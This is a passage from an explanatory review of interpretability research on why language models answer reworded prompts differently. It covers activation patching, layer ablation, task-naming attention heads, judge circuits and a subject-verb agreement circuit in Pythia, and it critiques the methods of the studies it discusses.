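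Low recovery might also mean that the patching itself failed. Labiosa and colleagues checked for this by copying the clean states into every layer at once. This replaces nearly everything that differs between the two runs, so it should restore almost every answer. It restored 100% in Phi-3.5 and 90% in Llama 3 8B, but only 67% in Qwen2.5-7B, 60% in Gemma 2 9B and at most 65% in Mistral. Labiosa and colleagues treat a model's patching results as confirmed only if this figure reaches 80%.

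Llama passes this test, and Qwen and Mistral fail it. Their recoveries split the same way (43, 0 and 3 out of 60), so the supposed difference between architectures may be partly a difference in how well patching works on them. A ceiling of 67% alone would not reduce recovery to zero, but *Fragile Reasoning* doesn't report its ceiling, which could be lower. This is because its formula copies position t into position t, even though changing "$5" to "5 dollars" can shift every later word.

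The larger Qwen2.5-14B passed the test with 85%. When Labiosa and colleagues patched one layer at a time in that model, patches to layers in the first third restored an average of 73.1% of the answers that typos had broken. This kind of repair therefore doesn't fail in all Qwen models.

### A cause or an unstable answer?

Removing a single MLP sublayer restored 29 of Qwen's 60 failed answers, although patching restored none. *Fragile Reasoning* treats a removed component as a cause of the failure if the right answer returns without it. But if the model gives two answers nearly equal probability, almost any disturbance could restore the right one.

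The criterion behind the count of 29 is also lenient, because a problem counts as restored if removing any one of 28 MLP sublayers produces the right answer. If each removal independently had a 2% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one would succeed on 1 − 0.98²⁸ ≈ 43% of problems, close to the observed 48%.

However, the successes were not independent. The average of 2.15 successful removals per problem means about 129 successes in total, all on just 29 problems, an average of more than four layers per problem. These problems may have unstable answers that many disturbances can change, or several layers may really contribute to each failure.

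Studies of ordinary wrong answers show how often such repairs work when the question hasn't been reworded. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, searched for layers that a model could skip or repeat to get a question right. On their easiest maths questions, the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B answered 50.0% correctly. When the search could only skip layers, it found a way to get 65.2% right, and when it could also repeat them, 89.0%. Skipping alone therefore repaired about 30% of the wrong answers.

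In an earlier search, *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025) raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on easy maths from 10.0% to 44.2% by skipping layers, which corrected 38% of its wrong answers. Both searches could remove several layers at once and try many combinations, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the 48% from removing one sublayer. The searches do show that a right answer after a removal is weak evidence that the removed part caused the error.

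Westerhoff and colleagues also found signs that the repairs were small adjustments. In Qwen2.5-7B, the search repaired 66.3% of wrong answers that were close to the correct one, for example in size, compared with 37.6% of unrelated wrong answers. When a repair involved several changes, undoing one of them made the repair fail in 56% to 61% of cases.

Several controls would help tell a cause from a lucky disturbance:

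- Remove the same sublayers on problems the model gets wrong in both versions. If as many answers become correct, the effect has nothing to do with rewording.
- Remove them on problems it gets right in both versions, to see how many answers break.
- Choose the layer on half of the flipped problems and test it on the other half, so that the count no longer benefits from 28 tries.
- Replace the sublayer's output with a random vector of the same size.

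Labiosa and colleagues ran a similar control for patching. In Qwen2.5-14B, inserting random noise instead of the clean state still restored the right answer in 20.5% of failures, so the clean state has to restore more than that to count as a real repair.

### Three ways to choose the responsible layer

Asking which layer is responsible for a failure can mean at least three things. Labiosa and colleagues measured all three on GSM8K problems altered with typos, scanning errors, stray spaces, changed capitalisation, speech-like misspellings or homophones.

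*Sensitivity* is how much the altered text changes a layer's activations:

LRD(l) = 1 − cos(h̄_clean, h̄_altered)

LRD stands for layer-wise representation divergence, and h̄ is the average of the vectors at all token positions. LRD is 0 if the two averages point in the same direction. *Causality* is the share of failed answers that patching the layer corrects. *Compensatory capacity* is how much accuracy on altered text improves after training a small adapter in the five layers around that layer.

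Sensitivity followed two patterns. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2 9B, the divergence was large in the first layers and had fallen by between 21% and 60% by the last. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, it started small and grew with depth. The growth was stronger in larger Qwen2.5 models. The ratio of divergence in the last third of the layers to divergence in the first third was 1.59 with 1.5 billion parameters, 2.90 with 7 billion and 4.10 with 14 billion. Two Llama models showed the same trend, with ratios of 2.08 and 5.29, though they come from different releases.

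Growing divergence doesn't necessarily mean more failures. In a test with three new kinds of typo, Llama's divergence at the last layer was four to five times that of Phi-3.5. Yet Llama kept 87% to 90% of its correct answers, while Phi-3.5 kept only 60% to 72%. This is a problem for the cascade explanation in *Fragile Reasoning*, at least as a way of comparing models.

The three definitions also identified different layers. Across layers, the rank correlation between sensitivity and causality was −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama, the two models that passed the 80% test. So patching tended to work best in the layers that the altered text had changed least.

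Labiosa and colleagues give p-values below 0.001 for both correlations, but neighbouring layers are so similar that the 32 layers amount to only about three to five independent observations. With five observations, even a perfect rank correlation has a p-value of about 0.017. Llama's result may also reflect two simple trends, since divergence grows with depth and patching works best near the start. Among the models that failed the test, Mistral had a correlation of −0.75, but Gemma had +0.39 and Qwen +0.03. The evidence does show that we can't assume the most disturbed layer is the one to restore.

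In Phi-3.5, divergence hardly distinguished failed answers from surviving ones through layer 14 for most kinds of alteration. It distinguished them best in layers 28 to 32, whereas patching worked best in layers 1 to 8. A fault can therefore start many layers before it becomes measurable.

### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

If a diagnosis is right, acting on it should fix the failure. The team behind *Fragile Reasoning* tried two main repairs. One was to fine-tune a few layers that their analysis had picked out. The other was a steering vector, the average difference between the activations of original and reworded problems, which they added at a chosen layer:

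new hₗ = hₗ + α · average(hₗ original − hₗ reworded)

The strength α was 0.5 for Llama and Mistral and 1.0 for Qwen.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (localised) | 25 of 222 (11.3%) | 27 of 222 (12.2%) |
| Qwen (entangled) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |
| Mistral (distributed) | 15 of 305 (4.9%) | 16 of 305 (5.2%) |

Llama's failures were the easiest to repair, as the team had predicted. But the repairs fixed only about 12%, whereas patching had restored 72% of the Llama failures it was tried on. The difference between Llama and Qwen in the steering test could be chance (p ≈ 0.09), though the difference between Llama and Mistral probably isn't. The team didn't report repairs at other layers, so we can't tell whether the diagnosis helped.

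That comparison matters because edits in arbitrary places can work very well. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a model with 1,024 attention heads answer more truthfully. They first used probes to choose 16 heads and applied a simple steering edit to them. The edit worked much better on these heads than on 16 random ones, which looked like strong evidence that the chosen heads encoded truthfulness.

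The researchers then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, and the random heads did just as well. Of 24 randomly picked heads, each edited alone, five matched fine-tuning the whole model, and none of those five had scored highly with a probe. A successful edit shows that a location can influence the behaviour, but many other locations may be able to as well.

The opposite inference also fails, because training a repair may work poorly in a place where restoring a state works well. Labiosa and colleagues trained adapters on altered GSM8K problems and measured the percentage-point change in accuracy on such problems.

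| Layers with an adapter | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | −7.8 | – |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

In the table, none of the diagnostics found a good place for an adapter, and the last layers were the safest choice in all three models. This is a weaker claim than their conclusion that adapters do the most harm where the diagnostics point. Patching had pointed to roughly the first eight layers in Phi-3.5 and Llama, but the worst results are mostly a little deeper. When they retrained the adapters, they also tried layers 10 to 14 in Llama, which lost 12.2 points. In Qwen, a different diagnostic, based on the model's weights and gradients, had predicted that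 layers 8 to 11 would be the best window, but they were the worst.

The likely reason is that a patch inserts the exact clean state for one problem, while an adapter has to learn a single correction and apply it to every input, including those that need none. An adapter in an early layer also changes the input of every layer after it. Labiosa and colleagues measured this on clean problems and found that early adapters disturbed the model most in total. On MMLU, where the model only has to choose an option, the harm nearly vanished, which fits the idea that small disturbances build up over a long written solution.

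*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already reported that causal tracing, a form of patching, doesn't indicate which layer to edit to change a stored fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the layers that tracing located with the layers where editing worked, in models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in another.

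### Answers that were cut off

In an early version of the adapter experiment, an apparent repair depended on a short limit on answer length. Labiosa and colleagues stopped each answer after 100 tokens, often before the model had finished its working, and scored unfinished answers as wrong. Under that limit, an adapter in layers 15 to 19 of Phi-3.5, trained with an added term that kept the adapted model's activations close to the original ones, raised measured accuracy on altered problems by 7.3 points. When they allowed 512 tokens, the same adapter lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. An ordinary adapter in Qwen2.5-7B went from a gain of 11.6 points to a loss of 7.5.

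The short limit had favoured adapters that made the model write less, even if its reasoning was worse. Westerhoff and colleagues found a similar effect in a system that chooses which layers to skip or repeat. On one set of arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.4% with a limit of 50 tokens and 89.8% with 512. Skipping or repeating layers raised scores under the shorter limit only because it made the model give its answer before its working.

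The same fault could create false flips. If a reworded problem leads to a slightly longer solution, the answer may fall beyond the token limit and count as wrong. Removing a sublayer might then appear to repair the failure only because it shortens the text. *Fragile Reasoning* doesn't state its token limit, so a reader can't rule this out. Researchers can check by rescoring with a longer limit and reporting how many answers were unfinished.

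### What a location says about memorisation

Finding exactly where a failure occurs does not establish whether the model was retrieving a memorised solution or calculating the answer. Suppose a model solves a problem about Omar's apples but fails when Omar becomes Sophie, and patching in the original state at the name's position restores the answer. The original name may have been the cue for retrieving a stored solution, or the new name may have disrupted a calculation, for instance by making it harder to keep track of who owns which apples. The patch would work in either case. A failure distributed across many layers is just as ambiguous, since both retrieval and calculation can involve many layers.

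Behavioural evidence is more informative about memorisation here. Zhang and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger in models that gave the published problems a higher probability, which suggests partial memorisation. The version of Mistral in *Fragile Reasoning* scored 39.9% on the new problems and 42.6% on GSM8K. Because this drop is only 2.7 points, memorised test problems probably explain few of the flips, which occurred in 45% of pairs, although the model could still be relying on cues that the old and new problems share.

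Patching could separate the two explanations if the researcher also changed a quantity. She would give the model a version of the apple problem with a new name and a new number of apples, then copy in only the state at the original name. If the name is a cue for a stored solution, the patch should make the model more likely to give the published answer, which is now wrong. If the model is calculating, the patch should help it reach the correct answer for the new number.

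## Why equivalent prompts get different answers

Tracing a change in answer to certain layers does not show whether the model used the same mechanism for both wordings. Both may engage the same mechanism, but one may engage it too weakly to determine the answer. Or the new wording may trigger a different mechanism, such as one that completes familiar phrases.

Researchers can tell whether a failure comes from a weak signal or a different mechanism by looking at which components are active when the model fails. If the signal is weak, the components behind the right answer should still be active, but less so. If a different mechanism has replaced them, they should be mostly inactive and other components should be active. Both can happen together, since a weak signal makes it easier for another mechanism to determine the answer.

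### Heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for a mechanism that works across two styles of prompt. Instruction prompts describe the task, as in "The capital city of Japan is", while example prompts only illustrate it, as in "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They used 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, a word's antonym or a product's maker, with several wordings for each. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the same antonym questions varied by up to a factor of four between prompts.

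The study covers 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, though not every test used all of them, and the main results come from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. To find the shared mechanism, the team applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head at the last token. This shows which words a single head makes more likely. They then selected heads in three steps:

1. They listed words that describe each task, such as "city" and "capital" for the capitals task.
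2. A head passed on a prompt if at least one of its ten top tokens was on the list.
3. A head qualified for a prompt style if it passed on at least 10% of the prompts in that style.

Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads, because their outputs name the task instead of the answer. Head 25 in layer 16, for example, gives "cities" for both Japan prompts above and "companies" for "The company that produces Mini E is". For antonyms, other heads give "opposite" and "reverse".

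On prompts that the model answered correctly, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of a task's heads. The threshold is loose, since a head can qualify even if it fails on nine out of ten prompts. Lists written by three other language models picked out comparable heads, so the choice of words has a limited effect.

It is less clear what these heads represent. "Opposite" names a relation between two words, but "cities" names only a type of answer, and it fits Osaka as well as Tokyo. In the example prompt, a head might also produce "cities" just because London and Seoul are cities.

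The same heads can be active without doing the same job, so the team used activation patching to test whether they did. They averaged each head's output over many prompts so that the average would represent the task but not a particular answer. They then scaled the averages and inserted them while the model processed bare prompts such as "Japan:", which it had answered wrongly. They kept the heads and the bare prompts the same throughout and changed only the source of the averages.

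Averages from differently worded instructions and from examples had similar effects on accuracy. Averages from a related task ("The currency used in Japan is") did not, even though related tasks share some heads. The heads therefore carry task-specific information that works across wordings.

### Weaker signals in failed prompts

Yang and colleagues then found that prompts leading to correct answers activated more lexical task heads than prompts that failed, and that those heads had larger outputs. The same pattern appeared when the team added more examples to a prompt. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active heads or the size of their outputs.

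To test whether the weaker signal causes failures, they replaced these heads' outputs in failed prompts with scaled-up averages from successful ones. This corrected some of the answers. It also affected a second group, the retrieval heads, whose outputs represent possible answers. For "Japan", these might be "Tokyo", "Japanese" and "kimonos". As the task signal grew, more retrieval heads favoured the correct answer, which suggests that the task heads help select the right fact from the many associated with a subject.

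Much of the failure remains unexplained. The team plots the share of repaired prompts for each task but gives no overall figure. In the test with bare prompts, the heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so some tasks depend mostly on something else. One candidate is the function vector, another kind of task signal, which comes from largely separate heads. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which instructions and examples produced function vectors through mostly different heads, so two prompts can share one mechanism and differ in another.

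A successful repair also doesn't prove that a weak signal caused the failure, because a strong enough signal could override a different mechanism too. In the team's own coding test, boosting the "Python" heads made Llama switch to Python in 90% of cases where the prompt called for JavaScript. Llama had been writing JavaScript because the prompt called for it, not because its Python signal was too weak. With a still larger boost, it repeated the word "Python".

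The comparison of successes and failures has a similar weakness because it pools prompts whose questions vary in difficulty. A difficult question might produce both a weak signal and a wrong answer.

### Competing tasks

Some failed prompts activated heads for another task. In one example, "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model was supposed to name the product's maker, "Dodge", but answered "America". The prompt is ambiguous because North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country. Ambiguous prompts activated the maker heads less and the country heads more than prompts that used a clear pair such as "Gmail: Google".

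The team found the same pattern in a task about lists of numbers. The model was right 94% of the time when the examples showed that it should pick the even number, but 0% of the time when the even number always came first in the examples. Those examples fit "pick the first number" equally well, so the model's answers were not really mistakes. In these cases, two tasks compete because the prompt is ambiguous. A paraphrase is supposed to leave the task clear, and the study doesn't show that paraphrases cause the same competition.

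The tasks may also be too simple to generalise from. Most have one-word answers and a short name. In three harder two-step tasks, such as finding the capital of the country where a park is, the heads recovered 12% to 50% of performance. The coding test changed the programming language, which is also easy to name. No single word describes a typical arithmetic problem, and a model choosing between "is" and "are" has usually received no instruction.

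*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, by Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), offers some indirect support for a shared mechanism. They compared a model's activations on the same texts under different instructions, such as naming a text's topic or its emotion, and fitted mathematical maps from one set of activations to the other. The largest part of the change was a shift that was the same for every text. The maps stayed largely stable when the researchers reworded the second instruction, so two wordings of one instruction tend to move activations in similar ways. These results are averages and do not show what happens when rewording changes an individual answer.

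### How much rewording changes a circuit

A direct way to compare two wordings is to extract a circuit for each and measure the overlap. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this for models that grade text. They ranked connections with the position-aware method of Haklay and colleagues, kept the highest-ranked ones, and calculated

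overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

If two circuits of 100 connections have 75 in common, the overlap is 75 / 125 = 60%.

That number means little without a baseline, because circuits from two samples of the same data also differ. The team therefore split each task's examples in half at random, extracted a circuit from each half and measured the overlap between the two circuits. They repeated this ten times and called the average overlap the split-half ceiling. If that ceiling is 60%, a 60% overlap between the circuits for two wordings is no evidence that the wording mattered.

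They tested two levels of rewording. The first changed only the instruction, for instance from "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5." The second also renamed the labels in the prompt, for instance from "Sentence:" to "Input:", and rephrased the question further. The table gives the overlaps for circuits of 100 connections.

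| Model and task | Two halves, same wording | Reworded instruction | Renamed labels as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammaticality | 75.6% | 67.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 75.2% | 59.6% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, inference | 61.7% | 74.0% | 48.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B, grammaticality | 34.9% | 56.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, similarity | 77.2% | 59.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, inference | 64.8% | 53.6% | 43.1% |

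The three columns average 65%, 62% and 42%, which fits the team's conclusion that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does. The individual rows fit it less well. Rewording lowered the overlap by 8 to 18 points in four of them, and in the other two the overlap was well above the supposed ceiling.

The split-half figure was exceeded, so it is not a true ceiling. It is probably too low because each half contains different sentences and fewer of them, while the comparison between wordings can use the full set both times. If so, rewording could matter more than the averages suggest. A fairer test would extract the circuit for the original wording from one half of the data and the circuit for the new wording from the other half.

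Renaming the labels had a clearer effect, reducing the overlap to between 32% and 50%. That is about the same as the 24% to 49% that Feldhus and colleagues report for circuits from different grading tasks. The circuits still shared 51% to 66% of their components, so the change was mostly in the connections between them. The check's results don't show whether the models' ratings changed, and different connections don't necessarily mean a different mechanism.

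The study mainly examines a larger change, from a 1–5 rating to a yes-or-no answer. Gemma 3 12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when the prompt asked whether they were similar. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same evaluation for both formats and that the inconsistency arises later, when the model turns that evaluation into an answer.

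One experiment tested whether an evaluation can be moved from a rating prompt to a category prompt by copying activations from highly rated items into prompts that asked for a category. On the inference task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, this changed 99% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the positive category. The rate was only about 4% in both Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The evidence for transfer between formats is therefore strong for Qwen2.5-7B but weak for the other two models.

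### Five ways to ask for a count

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) also attributes wrong answers to a late stage. The prompt contains the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and a question about how often it appears. The table shows Llama 3.2 3B's answers to five phrasings and the number that the logit lens ranks highest before and after the layer 26 MLP.

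| Phrasing | Before layer 26 MLP | After layer 26 MLP | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Count the number of times…" | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many times does the word…" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List first, then "How many times…" | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "Tally the occurrences of…" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| "Count 'apple' in…" | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Venkatesh argues that the model represents the correct count and that this MLP overwrites it when the prompt has a certain format. The first row fits that account, but the others don't fit well. The MLP raised the wrong answer relative to the right one by 1.75 logits in the first phrasing and by 1.06 in the second, which the model answered correctly, so its contribution doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In the fourth phrasing, the lens still reads 8 after layer 26, so the correct answer must have emerged later.

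Only one phrasing produces 14, and two of the five answers are correct, although the paper says that the model's tendency to answer wrongly survives most rewordings. Removing the MLP's output didn't restore the right answer in the first phrasing. The model still answered 14 when that output was set to zero, and it answered 11 when the output was replaced with an average from other prompts.

There is better evidence that the list's punctuation affects the answer. Separating the apples with commas, line breaks or vertical bars led to the correct answer every time. The MLP's contribution also reversed, favouring the correct answer by 2.1 to 4.1 logits. The kind of item mattered in the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, which answered 8 for ten repetitions of "apple" or "cat" but correctly counted ten 1s or ten 0s.

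The evidence that the model has the correct count comes from probes that predicted the number of repeated words almost perfectly. But every added "apple" also makes the prompt longer, so a probe could succeed by detecting text length, which is the aliasing problem again. Adding different amounts of filler before the list would separate count from length. The experiment also used only one prompt per phrasing, so its results are more useful as a warning against blaming a single layer than as a general account of counting.

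### Copying and recall in new sentences

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of wording on a much larger set of 10,000 prompts. A typical one is "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can copy "Indonesian" or recall "English". All the prompts were about facts that the model got right without the false statement. Earlier studies had identified attention heads that favour the true answer, including two in GPT-2.

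They first replaced "Redefine" with nine alternatives, such as "Repeat", "New fact" and "Pretend the following is true". Each of GPT-2's important heads still favoured the same answer, although the strength of the effect varied somewhat. This is what the weak-signal account predicts.

They then changed the form of the sentences. In the table, "plain" is the original form, "consider" splits the statement in two ("Consider X. It…"), and "people know" begins "Many people know X. It…". The last column shows the results after the team multiplied the two heads' attention to the copied word by five.

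| False statement | Sentence to complete | True answers per 10,000 | With attention × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain | plain | 412 | 5,032 |
| consider | plain | 2,186 | 7,651 |
| people know | plain | 1,928 | 6,988 |
| plain | consider | 603 | 6,175 |
| consider | consider | 45 | 2,896 |
| people know | consider | 761 | 6,126 |

Before any intervention, rewording only the false statement raised the number of true answers from 412 to 2,186. Whatever the form of the sentence to complete, the model gave the fewest true answers when the false statement had the same form. This also holds for "people know" sentences, which the table leaves out. Campregher and colleagues suggest that matching forms encourage the model to continue the pattern by copying.

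Boosting the two heads increased the number of true answers in every combination, so their general effect was the same in each form. The heads appear to suppress copying in general rather than recall facts, so boosting them helps only when the word to be copied is false. When the true word replaced the false one, boosting the heads tenfold reduced GPT-2's correct answers to below 70%.

Many of the true answers may not have been recalled from memory. In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the answer was part of the subject's name, as it would be in a question about who makes the Toyota Camry. With the heads boosted tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these cases and 23% of the rest. The wordings are also not strictly equivalent, since a model told to "pretend" that a statement is true should arguably repeat it. The two models tested, GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, are much older and weaker than current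 ones.

### Surface form as a trigger

In the counting and copying tests, features such as spaces between words or two sentences with the same form affect the answer without containing any information about it. They influence which process determines the output, whereas the wording of a memorised question leads to a stored answer. A model could have a general method for counting and still fail to use it when the list has an unfamiliar format.

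Like the grammatical templates that Shaib and colleagues studied, the copy-suppressing heads work in many kinds of sentence but don't track what makes an answer correct.

The weak-signal account has the most support where the task is easy to name, but even there the main experiments don't track individual questions across wordings. A stricter test would start with a question that the model answers correctly in wording A and incorrectly in wording B. Suppose the lexical task heads have an average output size of 4 in A and 3 in B. The researcher would raise it to 4 in B and, separately, lower it to 3 in A. If the first change restores the right answer and the second makes the model answer A incorrectly, the difference in signal strength is probably the cause. If the model needs an output size of 8 to answer B correctly, twice the size that was enough in A, then something else in the new wording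 is making the right answer less likely.

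## The circuit for subject-verb agreement

A language model needs no instructions to choose between "is" and "are" after "The key to the cabinets", and only one answer is correct. Researchers have therefore studied the mechanism behind this choice more closely than the mechanisms behind answers to exam questions or word problems. The mechanism must record whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information to the position where the model predicts the verb, and make the matching verb form more likely.

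*Under the Hood* (2018), a study of recurrent networks, also lists a step that these jobs depend on: identifying which noun goes with which verb. A model that did all three jobs perfectly, but for "cabinets" instead of the subject, would still answer "are". This step matters most for deciding whether a model uses abstract structure, because being the subject is a relation between words, while number is a property of a single word.

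### Adjacent and separated subjects

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, ran an early causal study of agreement in transformers. They tested several sizes of GPT-2 and two other models from 2019, Transformer-XL and XLNet, on six sentence structures. For each neuron, they inserted the activation it would have had if the subject's number had been swapped, and calculated

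effect = (r after the change / r before it) − 1

where r is the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. If r rises from 0.02 to 0.05, the effect is 1.5.

When the verb came straight after the subject, as in "The athlete confuses", the effects of the most important neurons in GPT-2 kept growing until the last layers. When anything came between the subject and verb, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two agreement mechanisms. XLNet showed roughly the second pattern for every structure, perhaps because its training presents words in many different orders.

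Part of the difference may come from the sentence's layout. If the subject is the last word, the model predicts the verb from the subject's own position, so the job of carrying the number forward is unnecessary. The model could still do the other two jobs in the same way.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked at the steps in more detail. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned directions, called features:

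activation = Σ (strength of feature i × direction of feature i) + constant + error

Training keeps most feature strengths at zero for any one input, which tends to give each feature a narrower meaning. In Pythia-70M, a very small open model, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the agreement behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison favours features less than it appears to, because the error terms contain whatever the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct, and removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

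For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues found two routes. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs in general. In the other, features that detect the end of a phrase or clause help carry this information to that point. The circuit overlapped considerably with the one for prepositional phrases ("The secretaries near the cars"), and less with the one for adjacent subjects and verbs, much as Finlayson and colleagues would have predicted. But the circuit Marks and colleagues labelled by hand had a faithfulness of 0.21, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the behaviour.

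### The agreement gap

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account of an agreement circuit. The team studied ten training runs of Pythia-410M, each with a different random seed, and one run of the larger Pythia-1B. Copies of these models saved throughout training are public, so the team could see how the circuit developed.

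The test sentences were about people and came in minimal pairs that differed only in the number of the subject, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". A model passed a pair only if it gave the correct verb form the higher probability in both sentences, so a model that always answered "is" would score zero.

The agreement gap measures how strongly a model prefers one verb form:

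G = average of log [ P(verb that fits the first sentence) / P(verb that fits the second) ]

When a model gets agreement right, G is positive on the first sentence of each pair and negative on the second. Pythia-1B's final gaps were +3.48 and −3.48, so the correct form was typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

The team used the gap to define two scores for a component or group of components:

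necessity = (G₁ − G_average) / G₁

sufficiency = (G₁ − G_swapped) / (G₁ − G₂)

G₁ and G₂ are the gaps on the first and second sentences. G_average is the gap on the first sentence after mean-ablating the components, and G_swapped is the gap after replacing their activations with those from the second sentence. For the team's final circuit, mean ablation lowered the gap to 0.76, so necessity was (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%. Swapping activations changed the gap to −2.29, so sufficiency was (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%.

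Unlike faithfulness, sufficiency leaves the rest of the model running and measures whether the circuit can override it.

### Early learning, later reorganisation

At training step 512, every model still preferred the singular verb almost regardless of the subject. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9%, and Pythia-1B scored 99.0%.

Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, scored each combination of subject and attractor separately and found an intermediate stage in models from the same family. At first the models almost always preferred "is", the more frequent word. Accuracy then rose for plural subjects, unless a singular noun came before the verb, and fell sharply for singular subjects followed by a plural noun, as it would under a nearest-noun rule. Accuracy improved for every combination only after that.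 These changes were not visible in the average over all combinations.

Yao and colleagues found that the circuit kept changing after the behaviour had settled. They ranked neurons at the subject's position with a gradient method and estimated the circuit's size as the number of top-ranked neurons needed for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50%. In Pythia-1B, the estimate fell from 555 neurons at step 2,000 to 31 at the end of training. In the eight smaller runs without training disruptions, it fell from 345–766 neurons to 6–58.

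The attention heads that carry the subject's number also changed. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 carried most of this information early on, but by the end a head in layer 13 had replaced them and scored at least 67% on both measures by itself. Many of the important neurons stayed the same but began to send their information through the new head. The leading head also changed in six of the ten smaller runs.

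After a sudden rise in training loss in one of the two disrupted runs, none of the 12 most important subject neurons from step 50,000 were in the final set of 30, but agreement accuracy had not fallen.

Yao and colleagues compare the shrinking circuit to networks that first memorise their training examples and later replace them with a more compact general rule. The resemblance isn't evidence that the early circuit was memorised, because a circuit of 555 neurons could be as general as one of 31. At step 2,000 the models already handled test sentences outside the set used to find the circuit, and the team tested transfer to other sentence types only for the final circuit.

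### Eighteen neurons and one head

The final circuit in Pythia-1B has ten neurons at the subject's position, the head in layer 13, and eight neurons at the position where the model predicts the verb. Each part corresponds to one of the three jobs.

The ten subject neurons detect plural nouns. Yao and colleagues measured them on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and on 144 other words. A typical one, in layer 5, had an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on words that weren't nouns. The circuit therefore represents singular as the absence of a plural signal.

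The head then carries the number to the last position. Nearly all of its effect comes from a single direction in its 256-dimensional output, which the team found with distributed alignment search, a method that learns which direction to swap between two inputs. Swapping only that direction gave a sufficiency of 71%, compared with 68% for the whole head, while swapping the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) reports a similar arrangement in a different model, where one attention head writes the subject's number along a single direction and a later neuron reads it.

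Of the eight neurons at the last position, three make the correct verb form more likely and five make it less likely. Ablating all five increased the agreement gap by 24.7%. Their function is unclear, but leaving them out of the circuit would have overstated how strongly the mechanism favours the correct verb form.

The circuit is only part of the mechanism. When it was removed, the model still preferred the correct verb by about two to one on average, because other routes carry number information, including one of the old heads in layer 15 and neurons at the preposition. The circuit starts after the first MLP layer, which the team excluded because ablating it damaged predictions too much. They suggest this layer may construct the number information that the circuit passes on. They built the circuit partly by hand, from 21 candidates, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different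 set.

### Transfer to other sentences

Yao and colleagues found the circuit using only sentences with a prepositional phrase, then tested it on others. A dash in the table means they reported only sufficiency.

| Test | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original type | "The guard near the doctors" | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
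| Object relative clause | "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
| No second noun | "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| Natural text | "The strength of the rearguards" | 73% | 82% |
| 13 new subject nouns | "The lawyer near the doctors" | – | 82% |
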